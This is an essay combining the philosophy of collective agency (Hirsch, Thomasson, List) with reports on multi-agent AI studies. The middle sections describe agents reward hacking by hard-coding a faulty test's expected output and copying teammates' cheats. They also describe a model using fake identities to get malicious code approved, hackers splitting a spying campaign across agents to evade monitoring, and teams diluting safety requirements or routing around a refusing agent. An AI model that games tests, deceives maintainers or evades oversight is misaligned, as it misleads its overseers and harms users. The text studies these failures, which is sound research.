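- The simple model never merges different inputs to which the group directly responds. (In symbols, τ is one-to-one on those inputs.)

Fixed members respond to each input in the same way in every situation, and so does the group in the simple model if that model distinguishes the inputs. A translator that always answers French messages in French and German messages in German has a fixed policy, but in a simple model that records only "a message arrived", it would seem to change its policy whenever more of its customers were German.

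Developers would like to use results of this kind to show that agents are not secretly working together. Jørgensen and colleagues mention debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other, which could fail if the debaters colluded. However, it is hard to meet both conditions with language models. A model whose weights no longer change has a fixed policy if we count everything it reads as input. But a useful simple model of several such agents would have to merge many different texts, and then the result no longer applies.

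### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

In the simulation, the citizens of five countries vote on how much their own country will pollute. Each citizen has a utility function of the form

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five. We can read aq as the benefits of polluting, bq² as a local cost that eventually outgrows them, and dQ² as the harm done by the total. The numbers a, b and d vary between citizens, and a tax or a campaign can lower a citizen's a. The votes lead to a Nash equilibrium, a result in which no citizen could do better by voting differently while everyone else's vote stayed the same.

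The simple model replaces the 1,000 citizens with five agents, the countries, each with a utility function Aq − Bq² − DQ². A country does best when a little more pollution would bring neither gain nor loss, which gives

q = A/2B − (D/B)Q.

For example, take two countries that both have A = 8, B = 1 and D = 0.5. Each pollutes 2 units, for a total of 4. If a tax lowers A to 6 in one country, the model predicts that it will cut its pollution to 1.25 and that the untaxed country will raise its own to 2.25, because the world is now cleaner.

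Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 random sets of taxes to estimate how each set affected the five countries' values of A/B. They then used the simple model to predict pollution under 500 new sets, with three voting rules. As a baseline, they always predicted the pollution expected without taxes. The table gives the average errors, added up over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Error when countries are agents | Error of the baseline | Difference |
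|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their a, b and d, and a system of payments gives them an incentive to report honestly. The country then chooses the pollution level that gives its citizens the highest total utility. The sum of functions of this form has the same form. For instance, 3q − q² and 5q − 2q² sum to 8q − 3q². So the country behaves exactly like an agent whose A, B and D are its citizens' totals, and the small remaining error comes from imperfect estimates.

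Under median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred pollution levels. No formula guarantees that the country will behave like an agent, and a tax can change which citizen is in the middle. The agent model still predicts well, probably because even the smallest country has 99 citizens, so the median preference shifts only gradually as taxes change.

At each vote, the country follows the utility function of a random dictator, a citizen drawn by lot. It behaves exactly like an agent with that citizen's goals, but its goals may be quite different at the next vote, so it has no lasting goal that would help anyone predict that vote. The citizens' values of a range from 0.35 to 0.65, while the taxes lower a by at most 0.1, so the draw can easily matter more than the tax.

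The citizens are the same under all three rules. Whether their country has a stable goal depends on how it combines their wishes, so nobody could tell by studying the citizens one at a time.

The percentages are less impressive than they look, because the baseline ignores the taxes. A model that predicted pollution directly from the taxes, without ascribing goals to any country, might have done just as well. The neural network was also very flexible, since it took the taxes on all 1,000 citizens as input and could give each country any value of A/B. Any five levels of pollution can be produced exactly by some values of A/B (for each country, A/B = 2q + 2(D/B)Q). So if every country had just followed an old formula that cut pollution by a fixed amount for each euro of tax, the agent model could have fitted that too.

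A stricter test would let a country's A/B depend only on the taxes its own citizens pay. The model would then have to correctly predict how countries respond to one another, as in the two-country example, and it could fail. We know from the mathematics that it would succeed under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, but we don't know whether it would under median voting. The 88.6 per cent is therefore good evidence that pollution responds to taxes in a regular way, but weaker evidence that the countries have goals.

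### From simulated citizens to AI agents

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and it can't show how often deployed AI agents form a collective agent. They gave the citizens their utility functions, but nobody knows what utility functions, if any, describe agents built on language models. They also assumed that the votes reach an equilibrium, but agents that learn from one another can cycle without reaching one. They could also test 1,000 sets of taxes, whereas the attack on Hugging Face happened once. They leave the application to language models for future work.

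Riedl (2025) did test real models in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, though for something other than goals. In the main experiments, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 60 and all ten guess 5, the total is too low, but if all ten then guess 7, it is too high. They can keep overshooting like this unless they respond differently from one another.

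Riedl measured whether the agents' guesses together held information about what the group would do next that no single agent's guesses did. Groups given plain instructions showed some of this shared information, but their members didn't complement one another in a way that served the task. When each agent had a persona, with details such as age, occupation and values, the differences between agents became more stable. The agents complemented one another to reach the target only when Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do.

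So a short instruction can change how much a group of AI agents works as a unit. But Jørgensen and colleagues require that the group would adapt if its goal or circumstances changed, and Riedl's measures don't test this. To test it, someone could change how the guesses combine, for instance by counting one agent's guess twice, and see whether the group adjusted as a single agent with the same aim would.

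### Does agency depend on the frame?

A deflationist can reply that agency, like existence, depends on how we choose to describe things. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can judge whether a system has agency only relative to a reference frame, which consists of four choices:

- **Where the system ends.** Someone who feels their way with a stick may or may not include the stick.
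- **What counts as the source of an action.** This depends on which causes and effects we put into our model.
- **What counts as a real goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- **What counts as adapting.** If a system always responds to the same input in the same way, we can say that it adapts to its inputs or that it follows one fixed rule.

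They describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, draw a stronger conclusion, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse will end up in a black hole whichever way it runs. Running at random is then as good a way to get there as heading straight for it, and whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. They conclude that measuring goals shows only how well a formal model fits a system, although they accept such measurements can be useful.

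*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) contains the objection that agency would then belong to the observer's perspective and no longer be an objective feature of a system. This doesn't follow. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, but once we choose which speed we mean, we can still get it wrong.

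The same is true of the simulated countries. Someone has to decide to treat a country as one thing, its pollution as its action and Aq − Bq² − DQ² as the form of its goal. Jørgensen and colleagues made the same choices for all three voting rules, but those choices did not determine how accurate the predictions would be. The error was 95.0 per cent lower than the baseline under one rule and 9.3 per cent higher under another.

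This answer works only if the frame's predictions can fail. A constant utility function makes everything an agent, and no observation could count against that. Allowing unlimited translations causes a similar problem. A proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) implies that, under modest assumptions, any neural network can count as carrying out any algorithm if the translations between them can be complicated enough. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) are willing to accept this, but they point out that most of these descriptions would explain very little. A good description helps to predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the answer is the same for both pairs. If the child has learned a general method, it should also work for a pair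 of arrows.

Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one way to choose between frames, but it won't always single out one frame. If we double A, B and D for every country, all the predictions stay the same, so two people who disagreed only about whether to double them would have a verbal dispute by Hirsch's test. Other disagreements about goals are not merely verbal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs towards cheese wants cheese or just to stop being hungry. Both descriptions fit a maze that contains only cheese, but they predict different behaviour once the mouse has eaten its fill of something else.

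## Cheating that spreads between agents: effects without a collective object

Researchers can study how agents affect one another without first deciding whether the agents share a goal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this for reward hacking, which means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking. The 17 experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in. Vaid preregistered the design and predictions of each experiment.

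Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, the task might be to write a program that adds two numbers, with a test that expects 2 + 3 to equal 6, so no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing special code for them, and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent would submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent might add a line that returns 6 when the inputs are 2 and 3.

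Some agents worked alone. Others could open a file of their teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Successful cheats passed, so they counted as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. Each network contained one planted agent that cheated in every round and 64 planted agents that always submitted honest code.

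### The results without any groups

It is natural to describe the results in terms of teams and networks. The table pairs these descriptions with plural paraphrases, which mention only agents and what they saw.

| Speaking of groups | Speaking only of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheating arises spontaneously in teams | 133 of 408 agents cheated before they could see any other agent's code |
| Once a team accepts a cheat, cheating takes over | 94% of agents that saw another's accepted cheat also cheated, against 4% of those that saw only honest code |
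| Rejecting cheats does not protect a team | 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, although an AI reviewer had rejected all but one of the 172 cheats |
| A team's bad habits carry over to new tasks | 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem, against 32% of agents that had started with an empty file |
| Cheating spreads through a network | 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest |
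| Warnings protect a network | After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated where honest agents had posted warnings, against 30% where they had stayed silent |

The second column includes everything that Vaid measured. Each measurement was a verdict on one agent's submission, and the percentages come from counting those verdicts.

Sometimes the plural version is also less misleading. About a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced this apparent team effect to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. When given this sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

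The contrast between 94% and 4% probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. Agents in that experiment saw whatever their teammates had written, and if some problems are easier to cheat on, an agent and its teammates will tend to cheat on the same ones. In another experiment, Vaid avoided this problem by controlling how many accepted cheats each agent saw. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the share of cheating agents from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

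In several experiments, the agents hardly formed a team. Vaid took code from an agent that had cheated in an earlier experiment and put it in the file as a teammate's work. The earlier agent had finished, and the new one only read its code. A restrictivist who thinks that agents form a team when they exchange messages would presumably deny that these two formed one, but the new agent still usually copied the cheat.

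Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, and both concern what a single agent reads. Agents may take the label as permission. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when they also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The file also shows agents how to pass a test that no honest program can pass, which would explain why so many still copied cheats whose acceptance had been reversed.

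The plural paraphrase is harder when Vaid counts networks, because someone who doesn't believe in networks has to say what there were 12 of. In this experiment they can count the planted cheaters, since there were 12, each worked with 255 other agents, and no agent worked with more than one cheater. Without planted cheaters to count, a nihilist could count sets of agents instead, as Hirsch allows.

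### Who is connected to whom

A statement about a network can still add to a list of facts about each agent, because it can describe the pattern of connections among them. Vaid compared clustered networks, in which an agent's neighbours were often neighbours of one another, with random networks, in which they seldom were. Every agent had six neighbours in both, so a list of each agent's model, instructions and number of neighbours would be the same for either network and would not show how far a cheat was likely to spread.

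The clustered networks were laid out like a honeycomb, where each cell touches six others. Suppose every agent that sees a cheat copies it. The planted cheater's six neighbours see the first cheat. Because those six share many neighbours, their own cheats reach only 12 new agents in the next round, for a total of 18. In a random network, each of the six has five other neighbours, few of them shared, so the total can reach 6 + 6 × 5 = 36. After three rounds, the totals are 36 in the honeycomb and up to 186 in the random network.

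As expected, more agents cheated in random networks (34%) than in clustered ones (26%). But Vaid says the design had little power to detect such a difference, so it may be due to chance. The spread of cheating also depended on the problem. On the second of the two problems Vaid gave the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, despite the planted cheaters.

Even on the first problem, some of the cheating started independently of the planted agents. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of agents cheated, but at most six in each network, about 3%, had the planted cheater as a neighbour. Some may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty file.

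Even if the pattern of connections matters, it doesn't follow that a network is an object in addition to the agents. The calculation for the honeycomb uses only 256 agents and facts about which of them can see each other's code. "Their connections overlap" is true of the agents together but not of any one agent, just as dancers can form a circle although no dancer is circular. The word "clustered" is useful because it summarizes 768 connections and lets researchers compare experiments. A follower of Quine would have reason to believe in networks only if the best theory of how cheating spreads had to refer to them as well as to agents and their connections.

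### What makes "There is a team" true

Most people would still say that there were teams in Vaid's experiments. Hansson Wahlberg (2023), in *Towards a Deflationary Truthmakers Account of Social Groups*, explains how this could be true even if there is no further object. A truthmaker is whatever in the world makes a statement true, and it may differ from what the statement seems to describe. Some philosophers think that raindrops reflecting sunlight make "There is a rainbow east of us" true, without any further object that is the rainbow. Hansson Wahlberg says the same about groups. "The university has a new committee" is true because of the committee's members, the university's rules, and the votes or declarations that appointed the members.

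This helps with a case that is awkward for the view that a committee is a new object. Hansson Wahlberg reports that his university often appoints people retroactively. Suppose a head of department declares in March that three people have been a committee since February. If the committee is an object, the March declaration seems to have created it in February. On his account, the declaration only helps to make a statement about February true.

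To explain how "There are committees" can be true without committees as objects, he distinguishes two readings of "there is":

- On the objectual reading, the sentence is true only if some object is a committee. Hansson Wahlberg thinks that on this reading it is false.
- On the substitutional reading, it is true if we can put a name in the gap in "___ is a committee" and get a true sentence. "The climate committee is a committee" is such a sentence, and the members and the rules make it true, although its subject refers to no object. Groups without names count too, because we could have named them.

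Hansson Wahlberg argues that groups need not be real objects for statements about what they cause to be true, because a causal statement can be true without a physical process connecting the two things it mentions. People can correctly say that a gardener's failure to water the flowers made them wither, even though a failure is not an object that acts on flowers. "The team led the new agent to cheat" can likewise be true because one agent wrote some code and another read it.

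Thomasson would accept the same ordinary statements about groups on much the same grounds. Hansson Wahlberg's truthmakers are roughly the facts that meet her application conditions, and he acknowledges that the two accounts are close. But Thomasson concludes that groups exist, while he adds that in a stricter sense they do not.

Thomasson (2020), in *Truthmakers and Easy Ontology*, doubts that anyone could find out what there is in a stricter sense of this kind. She is responding to Ross Cameron, who thinks metaphysicians can discover which things are the fundamental truthmakers. We might exclude tables from these because "There are particles arranged table-wise" already guarantees that there is a table. But we could also invent a language that says "It's particling here", like the English "It's raining". That sentence guarantees that there are particles, so by the same reasoning we could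 exclude particles.

Hansson Wahlberg gives little support to the first engineer, who believes in the coder but not in the team. Hansson Wahlberg assumes for convenience that individuals exist, but he is open to the idea that only particles or fields are ultimately truthmakers. In that case, the coder would be no more of an object than the team.

It is hard to think of an observation that could decide between Thomasson and Hansson Wahlberg. A message log that makes "There is a team" true on one view also makes it true on the other. The nearest candidate would be two sets of agents that had the same models, files, messages and connections but repeatedly behaved differently. That would suggest that individuals and their relations don't account for everything a group does, which would count against Hansson Wahlberg's view. But Thomasson's view doesn't predict it either, because she holds that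 the same facts about the agents settle whether there is a team. Engineers who saw it would probably look for an overlooked difference between the agents.

Thomasson's view seems preferable, because the stricter sense of "there is" makes no difference to what anyone should expect. Hansson Wahlberg's question about what makes a statement true is still worth asking when someone reports that a swarm did something, because answering it requires saying which agents did what.

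### Safe alone, unsafe together

The Cooperative AI Foundation says that safety can fail to carry over from single agents to groups. For example, agents that each accept correction may resist it together. The Foundation also describes two ways to understand how a swarm can behave worse than its members would alone. Contact with the others may change how each agent behaves, as in Vaid's experiments and perhaps on OpenAI's message board. Or we can treat the swarm itself as an agent that behaves worse than its members do.

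A group can also do harm without any change in its members. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which they gave to separate Claude agents. The company's monitoring failed to stop this. No agent had to behave worse than it would have alone. The plan was the hackers', so we don't need to suppose that the agents formed a group agent with a plan of its own.

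Something similar can happen when nobody intends harm. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams that ran on the same model. The teams did better on business goals but followed rules of conduct, such as those Anthropic publishes for Claude, less closely. One reason is that a single agent can stop a project by refusing to do it, while in a team the others stopped emailing the agent that refused and carried on. But about 78% of the single agents' advantage in conduct remained when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals.

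One of the tasks was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied it more closely in *Aligning AI Teams*. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The 100 test patients included 28 cases, so the agents had to catch at least 27, which would cost at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. They could not meet both targets and had to choose between safety and cost.

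With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by programs was on average 59 percentage points lower when a team of nine agents wrote them than when a single agent did. With Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about one point. But on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task. Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams often kept to their own part of the work and didn't deal with dangers that they would have dealt with when working alone.

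A developer can detect some of these effects by testing one agent at a time and letting it read other agents' work, as Vaid did. A test with an empty file would miss them. But a developer cannot learn from showing one agent a planted cheat how often the first cheat will arise in a real team, or whether the others will work around an agent that refuses. To learn this, the developer has to run the agents together, whether this counts as testing nine agents or their sum. In August 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation found very few tests of this kind in the reports AI companies publish about their models.

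In the most reliable remedy Srinivasan and colleagues tried, the agent managing the project wrote down the safety requirements for the whole program, and one of the eight coders became responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. Asking the agents to review one another's work, or giving them a group chat, did not reliably close the gap.

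## The corporation: reasons for choosing one way of speaking

The remedy that worked best for teams of AI agents writing hospital software was to make one agent answerable for the whole program. Creating a corporation is a much older, legal way to make something answerable for joint work. In Delaware, a founder files a certificate of incorporation and pays a fee. Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* sets the fee at 2 cents for each of the first 20,000 shares and 1 cent for each of the next 180,000, if the shares have a stated face value. For 100,000 shares, the fee is $400 + $800 = $1,200. According to Justia's *§ 106. Commencement of corporate existence* (2023), whoever signed the certificate and their successors "constitute a body corporate" from the date of filing.

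Fourie (2026) notes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that a corporation can then own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Filing a form and paying $1,200 can also change who must pay a business's debts, because if a corporation can't pay them, its shareholders usually lose what they invested but don't have to pay the rest.

The composition question hardly matters here. One signature is enough to form a corporation, so a new corporation need not be the sum of several people, and it can exist before it has hired anyone. Even a nihilist about composition could found a corporation or be successfully sued by one.

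### Describing a group and giving it a status

An engineer who writes that three agents worked as a team is describing something that has already happened, without changing anyone's rights or debts. If the description is false, we can use the message log to show that. A founder who files a certificate of incorporation does change rights and debts. The resulting legal status can be unjust or foolish, but not false, and a legislature can abolish it.

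We also learn little about what something is like from its status. Fourie reports a dispute between two philosophers of business, Peter French and Manuel Velasquez. French argued that a corporation's chart of positions and its rules for making decisions turn the acts of individuals into decisions of the corporation. Velasquez replied that only beings with conscious minds literally have intentions. He held that we can treat a corporation as if it had them, either because it resembles a person or because someone has declared that we should, as the law often does. A court can enforce a corporation's contracts without deciding which of them is right.

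Legal status can also be partial. Fourie separates legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to change them by acting. A newborn can hold rights but can't make a contract. A legislature could give an AI collective a fund to compensate its victims without letting it make contracts.

### What a group concept is for

People who have to choose a word or a status for AI collectives need some idea of what they want it for. Thomasson recommends starting with the same question when defining "social group". Some philosophers want the term to say which groups can have intentions and bear responsibility. Others want it to explain things such as patterns of settlement or income, or to expose injustices of race and gender. A definition that suits one purpose may be useless for another, so philosophers who offer different definitions need not be contradicting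 one another.

"AI collective" could have several uses too. Someone who forecasts network traffic might apply it to any agents whose requests rise and fall together. A safety team that wants to know how far a cheat could spread would apply it to agents that read one another's work. A court would want to know who launched the agents and who profited. The same agents might be a collective for the forecaster but not for the court.

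Thomasson thinks that everyday group words, such as "court" and "club", do have a function in common. They give normative structure to our lives together, which means that they mark how people are to act and how others are to treat them. Someone who lacked all such concepts would not know whose ruling to accept or whom to ask for help. She distinguishes three kinds of norm:

- **Internal norms** tell members how to behave. Members of a book club are to read the book.
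- **Structuring norms** give different duties to different positions, such as president and treasurer.
- **External norms** tell outsiders how to treat members.

On her account, people form a social group when norms of at least one of these kinds unite them. Left-handed people don't form one in the United States today, but they would in a society that shunned them as allies of the devil. The account also explains how the same people can form two groups. If a church's deacons are also the members of the local business bureau, they have duties as deacons that they don't have as bureau members.

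Thomasson is writing about people, but her account fits the July message board fairly well. Some agents observed a rule about who could change a shared file, and coordinators and recruiters had different jobs. The agents lacked settled external norms, because nobody outside had rules for dealing with such a group. Thomasson says secret societies can lack them too, since outsiders don't know who belongs. A company that decides what to call such agents may also be deciding what its staff should do about them, for example whether someone who finds one agent on a board must stop all the others.

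### Arguing about a word

People who disagree about how to treat something often argue about what to call it. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this metalinguistic negotiation. In one of their examples, two cooks taste the same chili, and one says it is spicy while the other says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes. But cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy, so the argument affects whether they add more.

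Some arguments about words are factual. If a visitor asks what counts as tall in this country, a local can point to the physicist Richard Feynman and say "Feynman is tall". Another local who disagrees is disputing how people there already use "tall". The two cooks, by contrast, are arguing about how to use "spicy" from now on.

The two engineers could have either kind of argument. Suppose the shop owner's insurance covers losses caused by "an AI agent" but not by "an AI collective", and the three agents' program has lost a year's invoices. It now matters a good deal whether there was a collective. If the engineers are arguing about the current policy, they need to find out what its words mean. If they are helping to draft next year's, they can argue about which losses the insurer should cover. In both cases, they agree about every message in the log.

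Thomasson (2016), in *Metaphysical Disputes and Metalinguistic Negotiation*, explains how this differs from the usual picture of a verbal dispute. An argument about whether a glass is a cup tends to end when both people notice that they use "cup" differently. But two people arguing about whether waterboarding is torture may already know that one is using the US Justice Department's definition and the other the United Nations'. They keep arguing because the word affects how people treat prisoners and those who waterboard them.

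Negotiation also helps Hirsch and Thomasson answer a complaint critics make about both. If both sides in a dispute about existence say something trivially true, as Hirsch thinks, or one side says something trivially false, as Thomasson thinks, it is hard to see why intelligent people would argue for decades. Thomasson answers that at least some of them are pressing for a change in how we speak. For example, a philosopher who says nobody is free may want us to give up the kinds of blame and punishment that the word "free" supports.

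Thomasson admits that tables are a harder case. Nihilists don't object to the purpose of the word "table", since their own phrase "particles arranged table-wise" serves much the same purpose. Many ontologists would also deny that they are recommending a way to talk, and *That's not the issue* argues against reading their disputes this way. Thomasson replies that people's reports of their own intentions are weak evidence. She points out that ontologists often defend their views as simpler than rival views, which is a better reason to choose a set of concepts than to claim a discovery.

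To test this, the engineers could first agree on who pays for the lost invoices and how next year's policy should read. If they still disagree about whether there was a fourth thing, they were not arguing only about insurance. Philosophers would probably keep arguing at that point, though lawyers probably would not.

Thomasson's *Rethinking Metaphysics* (2025) treats choices of this kind as the main work of metaphysics. In a Dartmouth interview, *A Revolutionary Approach to Metaphysics* (2025), she says that people will have to decide, rather than discover, what a person is. They will have to decide whether elephants or AI systems count, and they can give reasons, such as an animal's intelligence and social life. In *Metaphysics doesn't describe the world, it allows us to change it*, she criticises philosophers for assuming that every noun is meant to pick out a part of the world that we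 could then investigate.

Williamson (2026), in a review of *Rethinking Metaphysics*, answers that a sentence can have many uses and still be true or false. Someone may say "It's cold outside" to get a window closed, but the sentence still means that it is cold outside. He is right, and this matters for incident reports. A company might say "The swarm did it" to excuse itself, but readers can still ask whether that is true.

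### Who answers for what a swarm does

List thinks work on group agents is a useful template for thinking about AI. Corporations and some AI systems can both make decisions with serious consequences, so both raise the question of whether they can be responsible for what they do or whether a human must always answer for them. List suggests that we can see group agency as a special case of artificial intelligence. But he doesn't think every joint action produces a group agent. When workers go on strike, the agents are still the individual workers. By the same standard, hundreds of AI agents could attack a company together without forming a group agent.

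Fourie classifies agents by whether their agency is legal or moral, whether they are individuals or collectives, and whether they are human. This gives eight combinations.

| Possible agent | Legal agency | Moral agency |
|---|---|---|
| An individual human, such as a competent adult | Conventional | Conventional |
| A human collective, such as a nation | Contested | Contested |
| A non-human individual, such as one AI system | Controversial | Controversial |
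| A non-human collective, such as a corporation | Conventional | Contested |

The legal agency of corporations is conventional because legislatures and courts have long granted it. Nobody filed a certificate of incorporation for the agents on the July message board. So although an AI collective seems to belong in the last row of the table, it would be misleading to infer that its legal agency is less controversial than that of a single AI agent.

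Someone who reports a harm has to choose words to describe it before any legislature acts. For example, suppose a server fails if it receives more than 10,000 requests a second. Two hundred agents with different owners each send it 100 requests a second, which adds up to 20,000, and the failure costs $1 million.

One report says that a swarm brought down the server. That describes what happened to the victim, but a swarm owns no property. If a court held only the swarm liable, the victim would get nothing, and the swarm's owners would want it to take the blame. Corporations are less of a problem because they can own money, though even they protect their shareholders from liability.

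Another report describes the agents one at a time. Each owner can then truthfully say that their 100 requests alone would never have harmed the server, and that the other 19,900 would have brought it down anyway, so nobody seems to have caused the failure. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap people fear from new AI systems comes down to this problem and to collective agency.

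A report can avoid mentioning a swarm and still say truly that "the agents together brought down the server". A court could divide the damages according to how many requests each agent sent, which comes to $5,000 per agent. A company that had launched 150 of the agents would owe $750,000. The victim needs a rule for dividing the cost, and such a rule works equally well whether the report says "swarm" or "the agents together".

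The better choice of words therefore depends on who launched the agents. If they have many owners, naming the swarm is useful because it draws attention to a harm that is easy to miss in two hundred separate reports. OpenAI had launched all the agents on the July message board. Naming a collective there adds less, because the company can already answer for them, and it may lead readers to forget the company. Fourie observes that nobody had attributed the unauthorised actions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 to the companies or to particular developers.

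New laws could assign responsibility in advance. List tentatively proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its builders have made it able to act as a moral agent, or if someone has agreed to take over liability for what it does. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that the first condition is too demanding, and that a transfer of liability fills the responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group in question responsible. The second objection applies more strongly to blame than to payment, because a contract can settle who pays for the server without showing that the payer did anything wrong. The server's owner may care only about the payment.

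Fourie is willing to consider legal agency for AI systems, but only in addition to the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers. It would still be hard to say how an AI system could bear duties, or what should happen when it broke them.

### Does usefulness show what exists?

A critic can object that none of this bears on whether AI collectives exist, because the convenience of speaking of swarms is only a fact about courts. Thomasson herself describes a more ambitious version of the objection: metaphysics has to come first because we should adopt only concepts that refer to things that really exist.

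A deflationist can accept the simple version. On Thomasson's view, usefulness is a reason to have a word with certain application conditions, and the facts then determine whether it applies. Fourie describes a test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created several fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer might have found it natural to blame a group, but one model was using all the identities.

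Thomasson rejects the more ambitious version. She thinks virtues such as simplicity show only that a set of concepts is convenient for us, not that it matches reality. Carnap held the same view about frameworks.

Williamson disagrees. He thinks that a theory's success in unifying facts can be evidence that it is true, in metaphysics as well as in physics, where Newton explained falling objects and the orbits of planets with one theory. He also points out that practical choices depend on knowledge. For example, engineers who design a bridge ought to know that it is unlikely to fall down. And a convenient rule can turn out to be contradictory. Thomasson's rule takes us from "That house is red" to "That house has the property of being red". If the rule has no exceptions, it also gives us the property of not being a property of itself, which is a property of itself if and only if it isn't.

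A deflationist can agree about the bridge. Whether companies pay less when reports blame a swarm is a factual question, and anyone recommending a vocabulary should want to know the answer. The contradiction shows that rules for new words need checking, but it doesn't count against a rule as modest as the engineers' rule for "collective".

Newton's example is more of a challenge because it shows that "useful" can mean two things. If we can't explain what a group does without ascribing goals to it, List thinks we have a provisional reason to believe that it has them. That kind of usefulness is evidence about the group. If calling a swarm an agent only makes it easier for victims to collect damages, that may be a good reason to pass a law, but it isn't evidence that the swarm has goals. Similarly, a new corporation can legally owe money before it has made any decisions.
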